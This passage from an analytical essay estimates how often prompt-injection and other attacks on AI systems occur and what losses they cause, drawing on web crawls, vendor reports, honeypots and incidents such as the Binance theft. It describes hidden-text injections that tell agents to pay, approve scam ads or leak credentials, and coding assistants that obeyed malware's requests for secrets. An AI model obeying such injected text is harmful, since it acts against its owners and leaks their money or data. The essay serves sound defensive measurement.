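Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8 per cent of the injections in plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as code that makes the text invisible, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Pages in the other formats keep those signs but can be too long for a model to process. Khodayari and colleagues warn against mistaking the resulting errors for resistance, although leaving out the failed trials raises the two lowest rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent.

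The commercial models followed the injected instructions in five of 800 trials. They flagged the injection about a quarter of the time, more often than the other groups did. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but followed it anyway.

Models followed the injected instructions in 1.6 per cent of all trials. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injection about every four months and, at that rate, follow one about every 22 years. A million such agents would together follow about 125 injections a day, most of them trivial, such as an instruction to answer in German.

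Real agents don't choose pages at random. The researchers found fewer injections on the most popular websites, which would make encounters rarer, but an attacker can make them more common by pushing a page up the search results. The researchers tested only summaries, so the results don't show how often an agent with access to email or money would carry out a harmful instruction.

### What security companies have counted

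Companies that sell protection against attacks can see their customers' traffic, which outside researchers usually can't. But they have a commercial reason to make the danger look large, so it is worth checking exactly what they measured.

Check Point says on a marketing page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, that indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold" in three months. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that the fivefold rise, between March and May, was in detections of "longer malicious payloads", which approached 1 per cent of the prompts it observed in May. The researchers inferred from this rise that indirect injection was growing, since long payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages.

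That is a reasonable guess, but attackers starting to type longer prompts, or customers testing their own agents, could have had the same effect. The 1 per cent figure is a share of the prompts that Check Point observed, so it is not directly comparable with eight web pages in a million. Check Point sells security for AI systems, and its user community post about the growth of indirect attacks offered readers a 15-minute conversation about how it protects against them.

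Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that 28.6 per cent of the injections it detected were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 per cent to destroy data and 9.5 per cent to get past AI content moderation. The report doesn't give totals. Six, three and two cases out of 21 would produce almost exactly these percentages, and so would 6,000, 3,000 and 2,000 out of 21,000.

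In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The seller clearly stood to make money from human customers if the advertisement got through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a real advertising checker. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, and its article also lists four of the company's products that protect customers.

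Forcepoint, another security company, searched live websites for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten pages as proof that attackers are actively using indirect injection, and notes that Forcepoint blocks them. Several look like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another requests the word "cows" in every summary, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". A page that asks for a secret key may be part of a puzzle, because it also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking contests.

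Sewani describes invisible text that sends users to a particular website as one of the most widely used patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 injections with very similar wording, but all of them were on a single host. Forcepoint published its ten cases in the same week as Google's search, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cited the two together as evidence that the web was slowly filling with traps for AI agents. Although Forcepoint's ten pages can show that such traps exist, they can't show that the traps are becoming more common.

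The companies also count some of the same websites, so adding their lists together would count those websites twice. A page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. A website that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears in Unit 42's list and in one from Zscaler, a cloud security company.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest attempt at theft, a website with instructions for a fake programming tool. In hidden text, the attacker tells AI agents that they can fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or with a similar amount of cryptocurrency. The attacker also filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Zscaler traced ten such websites to one account on GitHub, a service for sharing code.

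Zscaler tested the attack by building an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, and running it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four of the models paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but all were larger than the amount requested on the page, so they probably came from something else. The wallet would not show any card payments.

A Zscaler research director told SC Media that attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. That would make each payment more likely to succeed, but at $3 each, the attacker would need more than 300 victims to make $1,000. The page showed human visitors the same payment options, so the attacker wasn't relying on agents alone.

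An incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, overstated the harm from these attacks. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes them as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler had reported no losses. Its agent had paid in a test with no real money at risk. A researcher counting the database's entries would therefore record an attempted attack as a successful one that caused harm.

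### What decoys record

Honeypots can catch attackers who never put anything on a public web page. Most of the AI honeypots in 2026 imitated servers running Ollama, a free program for running language models on your own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use it.

GreyNoise, which sells information about internet threats, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, all within 11 days. The messages from these addresses were simple, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, and were apparently meant to find out which models would answer. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was looking for badly configured servers that would give access to commercial models. The same addresses had often been used in attempts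 to exploit flaws in other software.

If GreyNoise is right, 88 per cent of its count came from one attacker making a list of targets. GreyNoise thought another campaign, which tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, was probably the work of security researchers or people seeking rewards from companies for reporting bugs.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), an academic study, found a similar pattern. It ran four decoys for 84 days from late June 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79 per cent of the interactions were requests for information, such as which models the server had. Most of the rest were simple prompts, many of them sums.

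Only a small number of the requests were clearly attempts to break in. In 82 requests to download a model, visitors gave a file path or web address instead of the model's name, in some cases to reach stored passwords. Other visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. In 27 requests, someone tried to plant a message asking the server's users to donate Bitcoin.

The number of interactions also depended on the decoy. One that gave only fixed answers, hosted in a commercial data centre, recorded 156,169 interactions, while a more realistic one on a university network recorded 20,465. Elzer and colleagues found that a few addresses sent huge numbers of requests, up to 63,690 each, while a typical address sent two or three. If one of these heavy users had stopped, the total would have fallen sharply without much change in the number of people interested in attacking AI systems.

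Companies with a wider range of decoys found more determined attackers. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security vendor Wiz, describes sustained attacks with tools adapted to the inner workings of each AI service. The attacks included prompt injection, credential theft and, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), cryptocurrency mining.

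Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has published two very different counts. From February to June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of requests that only checked what its decoys were running. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 "attack attempts". Some of these exploited a serious flaw in LiteLLM, the utility that TeamPCP had also used, within five days of the flaw's announcement. Under the work-averse attacker model, attackers typically wait more than 100 days before adopting a new exploit for ordinary software. The LiteLLM case shows that at least some attackers think AI servers are worth moving quickly for, though one fast case doesn't disprove the model.

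Zenity also saw intruders use exposed AI servers to run their own AI agents, including agents that attacked other people. This saves them the cost of computing power. Others sell the access to customers, much as the grey-market resellers of Claude do. Techzine reports that Pillar Security, another company in this market, recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026 and linked them to an operation that scanned for exposed servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

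### Which way are the counts wrong?

Searches for known phrases miss attacks that use new wording, other languages or pictures. They are especially likely to miss skilled attackers, who have good reason to avoid phrases that filters look for. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. Their method also weakens their finding that 99 per cent of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task, because many of the phrases they searched for are instructions to do so.

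Many attacks also happen where public searches can't find them. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, company documents or most social media, and a website can show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. For example, Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates, whereas ManpowerGroup alone reported hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year. An attacker who wants to hijack an email assistant will probably send it an email, so the web searches provide almost no evidence about how often this happens.

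Honeypots can miss skilled attackers too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an AI hacking program that identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed the signs of one, compared with 19 per cent without the list. Attackers whose agents can recognise honeypots may skip them. Honeypots also tend to imitate badly protected servers, so the attacks they record are a poor guide to attacks on services such as ChatGPT.

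Other biases make the counts too high. Articles about injections contain the same phrases as real injections, and Unit 42 put a note at the top of its article telling AI agents not to follow the examples below. Researchers also scan the internet for exposed servers, just as attackers do. Some defenders hide injections in honeypots to make attackers' AI agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own work, and Khodayari and colleagues counted 598 injections that served as traps for bots.

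Growth in the use of AI can raise the number of attacks without making any particular system more likely to be attacked. If 1,000 exposed servers each receive ten attacks a month, the total is 10,000. If the number of servers doubles and each still receives ten, the total also doubles, but the risk to each server is unchanged. The number of attacks per server is therefore a better measure of an owner's risk than the total, which is more useful for estimating the workload of the police or a security company.

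Check Point's figure avoids part of this problem because it is a share of all prompts. But the mix of prompts can also change. If people type fewer questions themselves and let agents read more documents, long malicious inputs may become a larger share of the total even if documents are no more likely to be malicious than before.

These errors don't cancel out predictably. The counts probably overstate the number of hostile people on the public web and understate the number of capable attackers in email and other private channels.

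### Do the counts fit the structural argument?

If the structural argument is right, we can expect people to try to manipulate AI systems wherever an attempt takes little effort and they have something to gain, even without knowing who those people are. The results of the web searches fit this prediction well. Adding a hidden sentence to a page takes almost no effort, and website owners, sellers, job applicants and pranksters have all done it for different reasons.

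The attacks on decoys fit this pattern too, since scanning the internet takes few resources and attackers can use or sell access to a model immediately. They also support Google's expectation that attackers would automate their work, although people scanned the internet for vulnerable servers long before AI agents could do it.

If the argument is right, attempts should also increase as agents gain authority and attacks become cheaper. The evidence for this is weaker. Google and Check Point both reported increases, but each company's data covered only about three months, and neither published the underlying numbers. The Internet Archive comparison is consistent with moderate growth up to October 2025 but doesn't show that any occurred.

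The small number of attempts at theft has two plausible explanations. Thieves may have had little to gain, because most agents could not yet pay for things or reach much private data when Khodayari and colleagues' pages were archived in October 2025, or when Google's last snapshot was taken in February 2026. Or thieves may have had easier ways to get the same money, such as fake login pages. In that case, giving agents more authority might not attract many thieves.

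Later snapshots could help to separate these explanations, because OpenAI and Meta gave many more people agents with access to email and payments in the autumn of 2026. Researchers could repeat the search with the same phrases, add a category for payments, and count hosts instead of pages so that one website with many pages doesn't distort the result. If low value was deterring thieves, injections that seek money or private data should grow as a share of the total during 2027. If they remain as rare as 13 in 15,387 while millions of people let agents shop for them, easier routes would be the better explanation.

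## What harm have attacks on AI systems done?

Losses are harder to attribute than attempts. Thieves can rob a company that uses AI without touching the AI, and a large theft usually has several causes. A case should pass four tests before it counts as harm from an attack on an AI system:

1. The attacker acted for real ends, such as money, espionage or protest, and not to demonstrate a weakness.
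2. An AI system was the target or the way in.
3. The victim, or somebody else with access to the evidence, has confirmed a loss.
4. The attack would have been harder without the AI system's weakness.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply because it depends on something that didn't happen. Without it, though, almost any theft from a modern company could count.

Excluding demonstrations removes many of the best-known examples, including six of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined. It also removes four widely reported 2025 attacks on AI agents. Aim Security used an email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data. Academic researchers hijacked Google's Gemini with calendar invitations, Radware extracted Gmail data through ChatGPT's research agent, and Invariant Labs used a public post on GitHub to access private code. These ten examples show that attacks can work, but the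 researchers did not have to choose a profitable victim or make money from their access.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had spent five months preparing, according to the company's own investigation (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

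In June, an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets, which hold and send cryptocurrency, searched online for an AI coding tool. He ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who he worked with.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for a position at a company that didn't exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware onto a work computer. Binance's security software didn't detect the malware.

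On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a digital key that let them deploy software on Binance's systems, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

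The theft passes the test of motive whoever was behind it. The FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and linked it to a hacking campaign known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denied this. Whoever the thieves were, they started laundering the money at once, using about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions within days, according to figures from the analysis company Elliptic (cited in Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

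Attackers also got in through an AI system, but only in October. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blames programming with AI in its headline. However, AI's only role in the June breach was that the engineer was searching for an AI tool when they clicked on an advertisement. Someone searching for a photo editor could have clicked on a similar one.

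Binance has confirmed the loss and made a preliminary estimate of $6.34 billion. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or blocked. If Binance recovers all of that, its loss will be about $3.5 billion. The company promised to absorb the loss and had replaced 98 per cent of the missing assets by 31 October, so the main harm to users was several days without access to their accounts.

The thieves will probably keep less than Binance loses. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then take the risk that the money will be frozen. They do the same job as bank thieves' money mules but can handle far larger sums. By late November, more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that exchanges cryptocurrencies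 without identifying its users, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026).

### Would the theft have been harder without the AI tools?

The answer depends partly on whether the attackers tricked a model into ignoring its instructions or simply used an engineer's computer to ask for things the tools were allowed to do. He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, gave some support to the second explanation when she said the theft might be connected with overly broad access granted when internal AI tools were introduced. InternetUA notes that the technical cause had still not been definitively established a month after the theft.

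If permissions were the problem, a model that resisted every prompt injection might not have helped, because the tools would have been acting on requests that appeared to come from a legitimate user. AI could still have contributed. An assistant that can reach only one system can't do much for its users, so a company has a reason to give it wider access than it would give a single-purpose program.

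Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thought the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the attack. He said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI ..." The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and in his view none of them required a model. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, which gives Segal a reason to emphasise the fake interviews, but his list closely matches Binance's account.

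Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The known steps of this theft provide little evidence for that, though he may be right about hacking in general. Elliptic's co-founder thought even the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, looked like ordinary automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent.

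Segal's view supports one premise of the structural argument, that AI systems give access to things of value. People who already controlled an engineer's computer still found the company's AI tools worth using. The theft is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems have lasting weaknesses, because Binance can narrow permissions that were too broad and has already rebuilt the tools.

The attackers at Binance got in by deceiving an employee and then used the AI tools to get further. The theft therefore also complicates the premise that attackers have no easier route, which treats deceiving a person and attacking an AI system as alternatives. Easy phishing can make attacks on internal AI tools more likely, because it can give intruders access to those tools.

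These attackers might well have succeeded without the AI tools. The FBI blames the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Investigators traced that theft to a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and did not report a hijacked AI tool. At Binance, the attackers already had an engineer's computer and could have tried to deceive the two wallet engineers directly. Seven Binance employees failed a phishing test the company ran after the theft.

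One way to express this uncertainty is to estimate the probability r that the theft would have happened anyway. If the loss is L, the share of it to attribute to the AI weakness is, on average,

(1 − r) × L

| Chance that the theft would have happened anyway | Average loss attributable to the AI weakness |
|---|---|
| 0% | $6.3 billion |
| 50% | $3.15 billion |
| 90% | $630 million |
| 99% | $63 million |

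Nobody knows r, but given the group's record it is probably well above zero, so attributing the full $6.3 billion to AI would be a mistake. But even if r were 99 per cent, the remaining $63 million would be large compared with most other known losses from attacks on AI systems.

### Five other malicious cases

Other attackers have hijacked AI systems for their own ends, usually with smaller or less measurable results.

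In August 2025, attackers put malware into Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malware collected passwords and keys from developers' computers. It also looked for installed AI coding assistants and told them to search for sensitive files. Some complied and others refused. The security company GitGuardian found more than 2,000 different secrets among the stolen data, and the attackers later used stolen credentials to make thousands of private code repositories public. The assistants that complied acted against their owners, but the malware was already running on the computers and could steal credentials without them.

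The same month, thieves took customer records from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Google's threat analysts said more than 700 organisations might be affected. Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among the confirmed victims. The thieves broke into the systems of Salesloft, the company behind Drift, and stole the digital keys that connected Drift to its customers' databases. They didn't need to manipulate the AI, and the theft would have worked just as well with an ordinary chat program that had the same keys.

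In March 2025, a thief got AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency and controls some of its own, to send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. According to the person who maintained the agent, the thief had broken into its control panel and queued two false messages. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped the theft, because the messages came through the control panel rather than a stranger's post.

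Some criminals want to use the model itself. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. This harmed the people in those images, though the harm is hard to measure in money. In 2024, the security company Sysdig had estimated that such thieves could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day for the owner of a stolen account. That estimate assumes heavy use and doesn't show what victims paid.

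The clearest case of an attack exploiting a weakness in a model occurred in February 2026 and apparently did the least damage. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an instruction hidden in a bug report could make the agent expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Days after he made this public, somebody used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version, which was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, without users' permission. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline reported no theft from its users. Khan believed that the attacker had copied his method, which fits the expectation that attackers prefer to reuse other people's work.

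| Case | Real ends | AI system was the target or way in | Confirmed loss | Harder without the AI weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Yes | Yes, for one step | About $6.3 billion before recoveries | Unknown |
| Nx | Yes | Yes, for part of the search | Stolen secrets and exposed code | Probably not by much |
| Drift | Yes | Yes, but not the model | Stolen customer records | No |
| AIXBT | Yes | Yes | About $106,000 | No |
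| Microsoft's image service | Yes | Yes | Abusive images and stolen computing | Partly, since buyers needed to get round the safeguards |
| Cline | Probably | Yes | Unwanted software, no known theft | Yes |

None of the six cases involved both a clear weakness in a model and a large confirmed loss of money. The attacks that cost the most came through ordinary software, stolen keys or deceived employees, while the one that depended most on fooling a model cost little. TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM fits this pattern, since the group planted its code as it would have in any other widely used program.

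Older frauds against face-recognition checks pass all four tests more easily. The fraudsters who took $77 million from the Chinese tax office and the man behind the $2.5 million unemployment fraud in the US all had to get past a model. Passing the face check led directly to a payment, so they had little left to do once they had fooled the model. Thieves who fooled an agent that can pay without asking for approval would be in a similar position.

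### How do the losses compare with ordinary crime?

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. About $2.8 billion of this came from business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or an executive to get a company to send money. The figures include only what victims reported, so the true losses were higher.

Ordinary break-ins can also be very expensive. In 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the US. The system they got in through didn't require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims worldwide paid criminals about $814 million that year.

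| Loss | Amount | Depended on a weakness in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime reported to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | Mostly not |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion before recoveries | Unknown |
| Change Healthcare break-in, cost in 2024 | $3.1 billion | No |
| Business email compromise reported to the FBI, 2024 | $2.8 billion | No |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.4 billion | No known role |
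| Ransomware payments worldwide, 2024 | $814 million | No |
| Chinese tax fraud | $77 million | Yes |
| AIXBT theft, 2025 | $0.1 million | No, although an AI agent sent the money |

These amounts measure different things. UnitedHealth's figure, for example, includes recovery costs and lost business, while the ransomware figure includes only what criminals received. But the amounts differ enough in size to allow a rough comparison. Known financial losses from attacks on AI systems in 2025 and 2026 are tiny beside those from email fraud alone if the Binance losses are excluded, but more than twice a year's reported email fraud losses in the US if all of the Binance losses are included.

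A total that depends so heavily on one event is a poor guide to the usual risk. The $2.8 billion in email fraud, by contrast, came from about 21,000 complaints averaging roughly $130,000 each, so next year's figure will probably be similar. One theft, or its absence, could change the total for AI systems by billions. Totals for cryptocurrency theft have the same problem. Chainalysis attributed more than $13 billion in losses between 2021 and 2026 to suspected North Korean hackers, according to Greig, and the Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that.

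The amount at risk also depended on what Binance kept in wallets connected to the internet. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold large sums that thieves can move in minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfers. The same intruders using the same AI tools at a furniture company would have had much less to take. The $6.3 billion is evidence of how bad an attack can be at an unusually rich target, and most organisations that introduce AI tools are not such rich targets.

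### What incident databases can and cannot show

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems, illustrated with case studies. The catalogue is useful to a company that wants to know what could go wrong, because each case study breaks an attack into steps that a defender can try to block.

ATLAS can't show how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. It labels some case studies as incidents and others as exercises, so counting them all mixes real attacks with demonstrations. Each case also gets one entry, whatever its size, so the Chinese tax fraud counts the same as the poisoning of Tay.

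Most harmful attacks probably never reach a database. If half of victims notice the attack, a fifth of those realise that AI was involved, a tenth of those report it publicly and an editor records half of those reports, the database will contain one attack in 200.

Publicity for new methods also makes them seem more common than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful attacks, of which ten use a new method. If a database records half of those ten but only 1 per cent of the rest, it will contain about 15 cases, and a third of them will involve the new method, even though only 1 per cent of all the attacks used it.

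News coverage of attacks often depends more on their novelty than on the damage they do. In July 2025, somebody inserted a malicious instruction into a public release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud data. The story spread widely, but Amazon said that no customer's resources were affected. If a company's support chatbot gives a few undeserved refunds, reporters are unlikely to notice and the company is unlikely to tell them.

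Binance's own account shows how easily the role of AI could go unrecorded. The company first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, and reported further points of entry only after more investigation. The attackers had made that investigation harder by destroying some of their tools and traces as they went. A smaller company might have stopped investigating once it found the compromised laptop, and the theft would have been counted as an ordinary hack. Segal pointed out that employees also have a reason to keep quiet, since anyone who reports a malicious job interview has to admit to looking for another job.

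Anonymous reporting could help with some of this. MITRE launched a scheme in 2024 for organisations to share AI incidents without being publicly named, but it relies on voluntary reports. Insurers and police forces could produce better figures by checking, in every break-in they investigate, whether the intruder used or manipulated one of the victim's AI systems. They would then learn about unremarkable cases as well as famous ones, and could compare losses at companies that had given AI tools wide access with losses at those that hadn't.
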